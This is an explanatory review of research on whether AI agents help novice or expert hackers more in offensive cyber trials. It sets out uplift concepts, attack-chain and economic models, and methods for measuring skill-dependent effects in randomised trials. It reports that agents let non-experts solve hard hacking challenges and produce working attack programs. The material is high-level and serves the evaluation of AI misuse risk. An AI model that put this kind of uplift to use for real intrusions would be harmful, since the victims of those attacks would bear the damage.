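# Does AI help novice or expert hackers more? Operator skill and AI agent uplift in offensive cyber trials

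## What it means for operator skill to change the benefit of AI

In computer security, uplift is the change in a person's performance that access to AI causes, compared with the same kind of person working without it. AI companies and governments estimate uplift to judge how much a new model would help someone trying to break into computer systems. An average can obscure differences between users, because a beginner and a professional may get very different amounts of help from the same AI system. It is not obvious in advance which of them gets more, since the system might supply knowledge that the beginner lacks, or it might be a tool that only the professional can use well.

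Whether AI helps novices or experts more affects the kind of danger it poses. If it mostly helps novices, the number of attackers grows because people who couldn't carry out attacks before now can. If it mostly helps experts, the number may stay the same while existing attackers work faster or take on harder targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

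Many AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra testing or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed its members' thresholds for hacking and found that they mostly concern low-skilled actors. They generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced actors, who may be able to do the most harm, though Microsoft's top level covers both. The Forum left open how to weigh help spread across many novices against help that lets a single actor carry out one large attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, puts the weight on the number of attackers, advising AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing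 to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

### The basic terms

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement, when AI access may also leave performance unchanged or reduce it. Someone who spends two hours following a confident but wrong suggestion can end up worse off than with no AI, so uplift here may be zero or negative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused the company's Claude models, uses the word to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate that after the fact, with no comparison group. A trial can measure the difference directly, but only for the task it sets.

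The operator is the human who sets the AI system's goal, steers it and acts on what it produces. An assistant is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that answers or suggests while the human carries out each step. An agent plans, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps by itself. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) describe this as a cycle of planning, acting and observing, which the agent repeats until it succeeds or runs out of its allotted turns.

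Researchers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a practice system with a deliberate weakness. A competitor succeeds by recovering the string and submitting it, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Competitions usually give every team the same challenges and a time limit, with more points for harder problems. They range in difficulty from school contests to expert events such as DEF CON's.

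A real intrusion takes a sequence of dependent steps, called the attack chain, whereas a single CTF challenge may involve only a short task. A widely used version of the chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, starting with reconnaissance (researching the target) and ending with whatever the attacker came to do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step does. The researchers acknowledge that this is a first approximation because it ignores partial success.

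Under that assumption the probabilities multiply, provided that each one is the chance of passing a step after passing the earlier ones. Someone with a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 5% chance at the fifth completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. Help that guaranteed success at the four easy steps would raise that figure only to 5%, while help that raised the chance at the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 33%. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage that holds an attacker up in this way a "bottleneck". Uplift therefore depends on whether the AI system helps where a particular operator gets stuck, and novices and experts may well get stuck at different points.

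### Three possible patterns

The size of the AI's effect may vary with the skill people have before they use it. In statistics, skill would then be called a moderator. Three simple patterns are possible: less skilled people gain more (skill-levelling), more skilled people gain more (expert-amplifying), or both gain the same. The success rates below are invented.

| Pattern | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
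|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-levelling | 10% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Expert-amplifying | 10% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Equal benefit | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Without AI, the gap between novice and expert success rates is 50 percentage points in every row. With AI, it narrows to 30 points under skill-levelling, widens to 70 under the expert-amplifying pattern and stays at 50 when the benefit is equal. These labels apply only when the benefit is measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, novices gain more than experts even in the expert-amplifying row, because they double their success rate while experts raise theirs by half.

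Experts can gain less from AI than novices and still succeed more often. In the skill-levelling row, experts gain a third as much as novices, but with AI they succeed 70% of the time, compared with 40% for novices. Novices with AI still succeed less often than experts without it. Claims that AI "turns novices into experts" are about this last comparison, and an uplift figure can't settle them because it compares novices with AI to novices without it.

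In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast the uplift AI would give attackers of different skill levels over the following two years. For phishing and other ways of deceiving people, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* gave the least skilled attackers the largest rating, "significant uplift", with the note "from low base". The NCSC still judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations.

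*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on an assessment by the security firm CrowdStrike and places the greatest benefit from AI in the middle of the skill range. The argument is that moderately resourced groups know enough to check and deploy what AI produces, but used to lack the means to work at speed and scale. A trial that included only beginners and seasoned professionals would miss a peak in the middle.

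### More attackers or stronger attackers

Harm depends on more than success rates, so the two may follow different patterns. Murray and colleagues split the yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. AI could change any of the four.

This example extends the skill-levelling row with more invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 novices each make one attempt a year and 100 experts each make ten, so both groups make 1,000 attempts. AI then adds 300 successful attacks by novices and 100 by experts. If an expert's success does ten times the damage of a novice's, experts account for 77% of the added harm, although novices gained three times as much in the trial. If AI also draws in another 1,000 novices who would not otherwise have tried, and they add 400 successes,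 the novices' share of the added harm rises from 23% to 41%.

A hacking trial can measure only some of these quantities. Researchers assign participants a target to attack, so they can measure the participants' chance of success and perhaps their speed. They need other evidence to estimate how many outsiders would attempt attacks because of AI, and which victims those people would choose.

The worry about growing numbers of attackers is older than AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls the "script kiddies" in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay from Schneier on Security. They understood little about computers and attacked with tools that others had written. Once such tools became widespread, the number of potential attackers went up. Schneier adds that long training tends to instil a professional ethic, and that people who acquire the ability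 without the training may have no such restraint. A reader replying under the essay objected that a huge increase in script kiddies need not matter, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That seems right for a well-maintained system facing attackers who all try the same thing, but it is less reassuring for the many systems that nobody keeps up to date.

Stronger experts are a threat even if no newcomers appear. *Offense at Scale*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a protection it calls "attacker scarcity". Experts are rare, and each can pursue only so many targets at once. On this account, a 50-person software firm is fairly safe from expert intrusion mainly because experts have more valuable targets. AI that saved each expert time would weaken that protection. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also argues that scaling up expertise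 can have different effects from scaling up basic competence.

AI tends to produce more attacks when it helps novices and stronger attacks when it helps experts, but either group can gain in either way. Irregular's *Threat Models* sets out a grid in which actors at each level of expertise may receive an "expertise upgrade" or a "scale upgrade". For a technical non-expert, an expertise upgrade could mean completing an attack from end to end. For a specialised criminal group, it could mean reaching hardened targets, while a scale upgrade could mean running the group's existing schemes on many more victims.

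### The kinds of skill an operator may have

Operator skill can mean at least three things. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field, here computer security. AI expertise is skill in instructing, steering and checking AI systems in any subject. General technical ability is basic competence with computers, such as being able to install software, use a command line and understand an error message.

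Trials do not always separate domain expertise from general technical ability. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta divided 62 employees into 31 offensive security experts and 31 novices, based on their self-reported experience. Hacking certifications, professional work in simulated attacks and practice in certain kinds of CTF counted towards the expert group, and everyone else was a novice regardless of job. But Meta admitted only people familiar with a Linux terminal, a text window for typing commands. Its novices therefore lacked domain expertise but had a fair amount of general technical ability, so their results are a poor guide to how someone who has never opened a terminal would do.

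Tang and colleagues scored security expertise and AI expertise separately. They based the security score on participants' self-reported expertise in the subjects that CTFs cover, and the AI score on how many security challenges participants said they had solved with AI. Separating the two is sensible, but the AI score also partly reflects security experience, because solving security challenges with AI gives people practice at security.

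AI expertise may matter more than security expertise. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis from Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration means building the software that lets an AI system link the stages of an attack by itself. If so, a trial that groups people only by security knowledge may be grouping them by the wrong skill. But building that software also takes general technical ability, so the kinds of skill are hard to separate in practice.

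The operator skills that matter depend on the task. Choosing a goal draws mainly on domain expertise, since the operator has to know what is worth attempting and what is realistic. In a CTF, the organisers have already chosen the goal. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a real attacker faces more ambiguous conditions than a model told to capture a particular flag. CTF trials may therefore leave out part of what experts contribute.

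The AI system also needs context about what the target is, what the operator has tried, and what happened. General technical ability is enough to find the relevant file or log. Domain expertise helps the operator pick out the few lines that matter, and AI expertise helps them judge how much to include and how to state the request.

Novices find it harder to notice an AI's errors. CSIS and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warn that less skilled users are poorly equipped to recognise false or misleading output. AI expertise can make up for some of this, because a person who knows how AI systems fail can ask for evidence or insist on a test without knowing the subject well. In a CTF, submitting the flag also reveals whether the final answer is wrong, but a mistake made halfway through may go unnoticed for hours before then.

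When the agent gets stuck, a security expert can propose a different explanation of how the target works. An operator with AI expertise might start a fresh session or break the task into smaller pieces, and someone with general technical ability may notice that a program has frozen and restart it.

### Why chatbot results may not carry over to agents

An operator using a chatbot has to run each suggested step, report the result and decide what to do next, so a lack of skill can halt the work at any point. An agent does most of this itself, so the operator's skill matters mainly at the start and when something goes wrong. This could shrink the advantage of expertise or concentrate it in a few large decisions. We therefore cannot infer from a chatbot trial how much skill matters with agents, or even whether novices or experts gain more from them.

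At RAND, Aguirre and colleagues gave a set of challenges to people, some of whom had AI tools. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to an AI agent. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a human stepped in mainly to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

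## Why agents might help novices more, or experts more

An operator who hands a whole attack to an agent still contributes at least the goal and the decision to stop. People who expect novices to gain most from agents think the operator's contribution takes little skill, while those who expect experts to gain most think it takes a lot. Others argue that this contribution is shrinking, so who the operator is will matter less and less.

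### Agents supply knowledge that experts already have

AI agents might help novices more because novices lack knowledge that experts already have. A novice who fails to break into a practice system often doesn't know which weakness to look for or which tool would reveal it. An agent can supply that knowledge, but an expert would learn little from it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) cites customer support, where an AI assistant helped less skilled staff a good deal and experienced staff hardly at all.

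Security knowledge is already available in textbooks and courses, but much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and can't fully write it down. Ide and Talamàs argue that AI can acquire tacit knowledge because it learns from examples, and that firms can run as many copies of the AI as their computers can support. Agents strengthen the case that AI helps novices more, because they apply the knowledge themselves, so a novice may not need to understand it.

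This works best for tasks whose output a novice can use unchanged, such as writing a phishing email. In its January 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected AI to help the least skilled attackers more than states in both phishing and reconnaissance. But it expected AI to give them "no uplift" in moving between machines inside a network, and said that kind of work would still rely on human expertise.

### Delegated work needs direction and checking

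Agents might help experts more because operators have to tell an agent what to do, notice when it is heading for a dead end, and judge whether it has succeeded. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators' skills fade as machines do more of the work, leaving them less prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this to AI agents, and argues that people need solid domain knowledge to step in when automation fails. Novices start without that knowledge. They may also fail to acquire it if agents do the work for them, since *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people learn to verify an AI's work by doing such work themselves alongside experts.

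*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who thought aloud as they worked with AI. Experts tended to break the work into parts and question the results, while novices more often pasted in the task and accepted the output.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the value of checking into a formula. A delegated task can succeed in two ways: the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. The chance of success is therefore

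p + (1 − p) × d × w

where p is the AI's chance of getting the task right, d is the chance that the worker detects a failure, and w is the worker's own chance of getting the task right. In one of their examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who delegates everything and never checks drops to 65%. One who detects half of the AI's failures reaches 78%, and one who detects all of them reaches 91%. The worker has to detect at least 38% of the failures before delegation improves the success rate at all.

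Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can help people more if they are good at checking its output, a pattern they call "verification amplification". People who are bad at checking gain little from it, so it is rational for them to stop checking, and their employer may then receive worse work than before AI was available. This happens because the employer and the worker want different things. In the model, a hacker working alone is never worse off for having AI, because they can decline to use it, though they might accept a lower success rate to save effort.

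Experts may also gain more on unusual targets. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Mythos model works best on software resembling its training data, such as the major browsers. It is likely to do worse by itself on industrial control systems, medical devices or the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

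However, experts don't always check AI output well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that they also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field. Success in hacking is also often easy to recognise, because the attacker can see whether they got in.

### Agents may stop needing skilled operators

The arguments so far assume that the operator still has something difficult to do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why people do less of the work as AI improves. In its example, a data scientist's job has five steps. AI carries out the second, third and fourth in a single run, and the data scientist checks only the result of the fourth.

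In their model, checking that result takes the same effort however many steps the AI has just completed. Once the AI is reliable enough, a firm does better to lengthen the run and remove the checks in between, even if a person would do some of those steps better. The gains may therefore come in jumps. Small improvements in AI change little until it is reliable enough for much longer runs. A firm may then need only one person, possibly a less skilled one, to check the result.

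Some hacking results already fit this description. Sperisen and colleagues report that RAND's harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technically trained people, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve them in under an hour with an agent, if they can install it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the Mythos Preview model to look for serious weaknesses overnight and had a working attack program by morning.

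These results count against the prediction in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". But the NCSC was forecasting advanced attacks from start to finish, and neither result covers a complete attack on a defended organisation. Schneier writes in his July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that AI systems can increasingly carry out attacks with minimal prompting, but that all of them still do better when skilled people use them. So skill could matter less than it used to and still make a difference.

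### A market model of who gains

In Ide and Talamàs's economic model, who gains most from AI depends on whether the AI can work alone. Each person has one unit of time and a knowledge level between 0 and 1. They spend their time on a problem whose difficulty is also between 0 and 1 and isn't known in advance. They solve it if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so someone with knowledge 0.5 solves half of all problems unaided.

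People who get stuck can pass the problem to someone more knowledgeable, called a solver. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers with knowledge z get stuck with probability 1 − z, so one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) of them. If h is one half, a solver with knowledge 0.9 can support four workers with knowledge 0.5. Together they solve 3.6 problems on average, compared with 2.9 if all five worked alone. Less knowledgeable people therefore become workers, more knowledgeable people become solvers, and competition between firms sets everyone's pay.

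AI then enters as a large supply of systems that all have the same knowledge. Non-autonomous AI resembles an assistant or "co-pilot" that can only advise people who are stuck. Autonomous AI resembles an agent because it can also attempt problems itself and pass the hard ones up to a human solver.

The table shows what people earn in one version of the model, calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations. People's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is one half, and the AI's knowledge is 0.85. Earnings of 1 equal the value of one solved problem.

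| | Before AI | With non-autonomous AI | With autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most. They still attempt problems, but now they get good advice free, because there is more AI than anyone needs and it has no other use. The most knowledgeable person loses in this example because AI competes with them as a source of advice, though they may gain in other versions of the model.

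Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most. In this example, the top expert can support about 13 AI workers, which get stuck on two problems between them. The expert solves both and earns the value of both. The least knowledgeable person gains only slightly, and would lose if the AI were weak enough, because it would take over routine work and the best solvers would switch from helping people to supervising it. People in the middle can also lose. Someone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses, and in this example their pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

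The result for experts changes abruptly when AI matches the best humans. As long as the AI's knowledge is even slightly below 1, the top expert still earns 2, because as AI workers improve they get stuck less often and the expert can supervise more of them. At exactly 1, the AI never gets stuck on anything the expert could solve. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people then always lose from AI. In the example, the top expert's pay falls from 1.58 before AI to 1, the same as an AI worker earns.

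This model describes earnings in a market, so it applies to hacking success only by analogy, and part of the analogy fails. In the model, firms bid up the price of autonomous AI until it equals the value of what the AI can produce alone. Having an agent therefore doesn't in itself make anyone richer, which is one reason the least knowledgeable gain so little. In a hacking trial, the organisers provide the agent for free, and the novice gets credit for everything it achieves. Other people's access to agents can also lower a worker's pay, but it doesn't lower a novice's chance of breaking into a practice system.

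The idea that experts can spread their time over many agents applies better to hacking. The benefit would mostly be extra attempts, which a trial with one target per participant would not measure.

### A five-step attack

A simpler model deals with success directly. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. An attack has five steps, and all five must succeed. The agent completes each step with probability a. When it fails, the operator rescues the step with probability r, which is 0.1 for a novice and 0.7 for an expert. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore

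(a + (1 − a)r)⁵

Each step follows the formula of Huang and colleagues, where r is the chance of noticing a failure multiplied by the chance of repairing it once noticed. For example, r is 0.1 for a novice who notices a third of failures and can repair 30% of those, and 0.7 for an expert who notices seven out of eight and can repair 80% of those.

Without AI, novices complete each step with probability 0.3 and experts with probability 0.8, so novices complete the whole attack 0.2% of the time and experts 33% of the time. The table shows the results with agents of three different strengths, with uplift in percentage points.

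| Agent's success at each step (a) | Agent alone | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Novice uplift | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 44% | 5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 37% | 73% | 37 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 79% | 93% | 79 | 60 |

Experts gain more from the two weaker agents and novices gain more from the strongest, with the reversal at an a of about 0.84. A mediocre agent fails somewhere in almost every attack, so it is of little use to someone who can't fix its mistakes. A very good agent rarely needs fixing, so the gain depends more on how often the operator succeeded without it. Experts already succeeded 33% of the time, so they can gain at most 67 points, while novices can gain almost 100.

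The view that operator skill will stop mattering corresponds to values of a close to 1 in the model. When a is 0.95, an expert adds about 15 points to what the agent achieves alone and a novice adds about 2. When a is 0.99, even the expert adds only about 3. The model is unrealistic for very weak agents because it assumes that operators always use the agent, even when it doesn't help. When a is below one third, experts in the model do worse with the agent than without it, but a sensible expert would stop using it.

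The reversal depends on measuring uplift in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, uplift is larger for novices in every row of the table. Even the weakest agent multiplies novices' success rate by about 21, compared with 1.4 for experts.

Which group gains more also depends on the number of steps. If the attack had only one step, novices would gain more from any agent good enough to help anyone. When a is 0.5, for example, novices would gain 25 points and experts 5. With ten steps, experts would gain more even when a is 0.95, at 75 points compared with 63 for novices. The same people using the same agent could therefore show a larger gain for novices in a short practice challenge and a larger gain for experts in a full intrusion.

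Another assumption is that the agent works equally well for everyone. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a variant of its model in which the quality of the AI's work depends on the user's skill, since skilled users prompt, steer and revise more effectively. If experts got an a of 0.95 from an agent that gave novices only 0.8, experts would gain 60 points and novices 37, and novices would lose the advantage they had with the strongest agent.

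The model also keeps r fixed as the agent improves, although a better agent may fail only on the hardest steps. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) explains that if an expert knows everything the AI knows and more, the problems the AI passes on are harder than average. If r fell to 0.3 for experts when a was 0.8, their uplift would be 14 points instead of 41, well below the novices' 37, so the reversal would come earlier. But if people and AI are good at different things, an expert may easily complete some steps that the agent fails, and r could stay high.

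The model also assumes that rescue attempts never do damage. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) allows for checkers who mistake correct work for an error and then break it. When a is 0.95, experts would do better to leave the agent alone if they spoiled more than about 4% of its correct steps. For novices the limit is about 0.5%, because they repair so little that even rare interference would do more harm than good.

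Finally, a depends on the target as well as the agent. The same agent might complete 95% of steps against a neglected system and 50% against a well-defended one, in which case novices would gain more on the first and experts on the second. Estimates of real-world risk don't clearly show which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues estimated how much current AI increases the risk from different kinds of attacker, partly by using language models in place of human experts. The increase was largest for phishing by low-skilled attackers, but they otherwise found no clear relationship between an attacker's capability and the increase in risk. Their scenarios also differed in the type of attack and the target, which would make any effect of skill hard to see.

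## How to estimate an effect that varies with skill

An experiment can give everyone the same target, randomly assign who gets AI, and compare results at each skill level, which the scenarios of Murray and colleagues can't do. The calculation is simple, but some common ways of doing it make AI's effect appear to vary with skill when it doesn't, and others hide real variation.

### The effect at each skill level

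Each participant has two possible results on a task: Y(1) with access to AI and Y(0) without it. The AI's effect on that person is the difference between the two. Researchers never observe it, because someone who has attempted a task one way can't attempt it afresh the other way. But they can estimate the average difference among people with the same skill s:

τ(s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = s]

E is the expected (average) value, and the part after the bar restricts the average to people with skill s. AI is skill-levelling if τ(s) falls as skill rises, and expert-amplifying if τ(s) increases with skill.

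The usual way to estimate this is a regression with an interaction term:

Y = α + βT + γS + δTS + error

T is 1 for people with access to AI and 0 for people without it. S is skill, and the error term covers everything else that affects people's results. The table uses the invented success rates from the first section, with S = 0 for novices and S = 1 for experts.

| Term | Meaning | Skill-levelling | Expert-amplifying |
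|---|---|---|---|
| α | Average result at S = 0 without AI | 10 | 10 |
| β | AI's effect at S = 0 | 30 | 10 |
| γ | Difference in results per unit of skill, without AI | 50 | 50 |
| δ | Change in AI's effect per unit of skill | −20 | +20 |

The AI's effect at skill s is β + δs, so AI helps experts more if δ is positive and novices more if δ is negative. The gap between experts and novices is γ without AI and γ + δ with it. If δ were −50 here, novices with AI would do as well as experts with AI.

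When skill is a test score, β can be misleading because it is the effect on someone who scored zero, and the trial may have no such participant. Researchers therefore often subtract the average score from everyone's score, which makes β the effect on a participant of average skill and leaves δ unchanged.

The equation also assumes that the effect changes with skill along a straight line. If AI added 5 points for beginners, 25 for people in the middle and 5 for experts, the estimated δ would be about zero, and the analysis would miss the peak that CSIS expects among moderately skilled attackers. Estimating the effect separately for three or more skill groups, or fitting a curve instead of a line, would show the peak.

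A common mistake is to test novices and experts separately and compare whether each result is significant. Suppose novices gain 20 points and experts 12, each with a standard error of 8. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but this doesn't show that AI helps only novices. The difference between the two gains is 8 points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends testing this difference, called the interaction, directly and naming the skill groups before seeing the data.

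T records whether people have access to AI, not whether they use it. This fits the definition of uplift, but it means that δ partly reflects how much people at each skill level choose to use AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience as they attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About half had access to chatbots as well as the internet. Some people in that group barely used the chatbots, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

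### Skilled people differ in other ways

Within each skill group, random assignment makes the people with AI and the people without it alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of AI on that group. But skill itself is not randomly assigned. Experts may also be more motivated, have better tools set up, or know more about AI, and any of these could explain why they gain more or less than novices.

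Suppose AI raises the success rate of people with AI expertise by 30 percentage points and everyone else's by 10, regardless of their security knowledge. If 70% of security experts and 30% of security novices have AI expertise, the experts gain 24 points on average and the novices gain 16. The estimated δ is 8 points, even though security knowledge doesn't affect how much AI helps.

If the researchers have recorded AI expertise, A, they can add it as a second moderator:

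Y = α + βT + γS + δTS + λA + θTA + error

In the example, δ is now 0 and θ is 20. This works only if the trial includes enough novices who are good with AI and enough experts who aren't. It also doesn't correct for motivation or anything else the researchers failed to record.

Someone forecasting which attackers will benefit from a new agent can use the simple comparison, because the experts in the example do gain more. But finding out whether a security course would help people get more out of AI requires a trial that assigns the course at random.

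Hong and colleagues recorded differences in AI expertise and tried to reduce them by giving all participants four hours of training in using chatbots before assigning them to groups. They still suspected that getting good help took more prompting skill than many participants had, and 40% of those with chatbots never uploaded an image for analysis.

### Measuring skill before assignment

Researchers should measure both kinds of expertise before anyone learns whether they will get AI. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth laboratory session, after one group had already had access to chatbots for four sessions, which could have changed how participants described their experience. They found no clear evidence that the effect on the cell culture task varied with earlier experience of biology (p = 0.27) or chatbots (p = 0.12). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less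 on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial couldn't show how experts would have fared.

Work history is one possible measure of skill. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 people doing penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and graded each person's experience on a four-level scale from résumés and project records. Such records are harder to inflate than questionnaire answers, but they are better evidence of what people have done than of how well they did it, since ten years in the job may have been spent on routine work.

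Screening tasks measure performance directly. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with repairing software flaws, excludes anyone who fails both of its training tasks, which is enough to keep out people who can't do the work at all. To estimate δ, though, researchers need a score, earned without AI, that separates the remaining participants by skill. A longer test does this better but takes time that paid professionals may not want to give.

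A competition record also measures performance, usually on harder problems than a screening task can include. But many professionals never compete, and a team's result may be a poor measure of its weakest member's skill. Recent results are even harder to interpret because competitors may have used AI.

Self-report is the easiest way to measure skill, and Meta used it to separate experts from novices in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a study of a small computing class, students' ratings of their own AI and database literacy didn't match their measured competence. If beginners overrate themselves more than experts do, some beginners will be placed in the expert group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting both self-reports and an objective test, which at least lets researchers check one against the other.

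Once they have a measure of skill, researchers can randomise within skill groups, or strata. Suppose a trial has 20 participants, six of them experts, and assigns ten people to each condition without regard to skill. There is a 14% chance that at least five experts land in the same condition, leaving at most one in the other. Randomly assigning three experts to each condition prevents this imbalance. Yu and colleagues went further by pairing people with similar experience and, where they could, similar use of language models, then choosing at random which member of each pair got an AI agent.

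### Noise in the skill measure

A test score combines true skill with luck, such as a question that happens to suit one person. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true skill. Researchers can estimate it by giving people two equally good versions of the test, since the correlation between the two scores equals ρ.

People with high scores tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. If ρ is 0.7, people who score 20 points above average have true skill that is, on average, only 14 points above average. In general, people who score W points from the average have true skill that averages ρW points from it. The AI's average effect on them is β + δρW, so a regression that uses observed scores estimates ρδ instead of δ.

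If the benefit of AI really falls by 0.5 points for each point of skill, the estimate will be about −0.35 when the skill scores have a reliability of 0.7, and −0.25 when they have a reliability of 0.5. The estimate shrinks less when researchers report effects per standard deviation of skill, because noise also makes the scores more spread out. The true effect is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which is 0.84 for a reliability of 0.7.

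This result assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to true skill, which may not hold for self-reports. If the assumption holds, noise pulls the estimate of δ towards zero without changing its sign. A finding that skill makes no difference is therefore weak evidence if skill was measured crudely, such as by job title. Dividing the estimate by ρ corrects it on average, but widens the margin of error by the same factor.

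When a trial tests two moderators, measurement error in one can make the other seem more important than it is. Suppose only security skill changes the benefit of AI, but the trial measures it badly and measures AI expertise well. People with AI expertise tend to know more about security too, so their AI scores partly reflect security skill that the security test missed. The regression will then attribute some of the effect of security skill to AI expertise. A trial testing Anthropic's claim about orchestration would therefore need good measures of both.

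### Regression to the mean

The same noise can create a false skill pattern when researchers compare people's scores before and after they get AI. Suppose AI adds exactly 10 points to everyone's score, and both tests have a reliability of 0.7. People who scored 20 points below average on the first test were partly unlucky, and their true skill is 14 points below average. On an equally hard second test, they would score 14 below without help. With AI they score 4 below the first test's average, so AI appears to have added 16 points instead of 10.

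People who first scored 20 above average were partly lucky. Their true skill is 14 above, so with AI they score 24 above the original average and appear to gain only 4. A reader would conclude that AI helps weak performers four times as much as strong ones.

A randomised control group takes both tests without AI and shows how far scores move by themselves:

| First score | Change with AI | Change without AI | Estimated effect of AI |
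|---|---|---|---|
| 20 below average | +16 | +6 | 10 |
| Average | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 above average | +4 | −6 | 10 |

Subtracting the control group's change gives the right answer in every row. It also removes the effect of practice, if seeing the first test helps both groups equally. Without a control group, researchers can avoid most of the problem by sorting people with one test and measuring their starting point with another, since bad luck on the first won't carry over to the second.

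The danger is greatest when a study recruits people because they did badly. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a company that offers AI to its low-performing employees and then credits the AI with all of their improvement. A hacking study would have the same flaw if researchers picked novices by their low scores on a short quiz, gave all of them an agent and tested them again.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

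A task can only show differences within the range of ability it measures, so its difficulty can make AI seem to help one group more even when it helps everyone equally. Suppose AI adds 10 points to everyone's ability, raising novices from 40 to 50 and experts from 65 to 75. On a challenge that requires an ability of 70, novices fail with or without AI, while experts succeed only with it. If the challenge requires 45 instead, AI makes the difference for novices, and experts succeed either way.

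Floor effects are common in trials with novices. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of participants to complete the core sequence of three tasks without chatbots and 40.4% to complete it with them. In the trial, 6.6% completed it without chatbots and 5.2% with them. In RAND's earlier trial, which Sperisen and colleagues describe, almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with AI.

One trial can have both problems. All 40 participants in the study by Yu and colleagues broke into the outward-facing part of the practice network, so that stage couldn't show any uplift. Inside the network, 17 of the 20 people without AI found no weaknesses, compared with 7 of the 20 with AI. This difference shows that AI helped, but the measure makes it hard to tell whom it helped most. Someone who nearly got inside and someone who never came close both count as zero, so skill appears to matter little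 without AI. If skill then made a visible difference among people with AI, the estimate of δ would include nearly all of that difference, making AI look expert-amplifying.

In the pilot study reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the task left little room for AI to improve results. The ten participants had no laboratory experience, yet three of the five without AI completed the task within two attempts, as did four of the five with it. Staff had also helped people who got stuck. The researchers concluded that a good task is one that hardly anyone can finish without AI. This suits a trial of novices, but a trial that also includes experts needs challenges over a wide range of difficulty, so that the experts have room to improve too.

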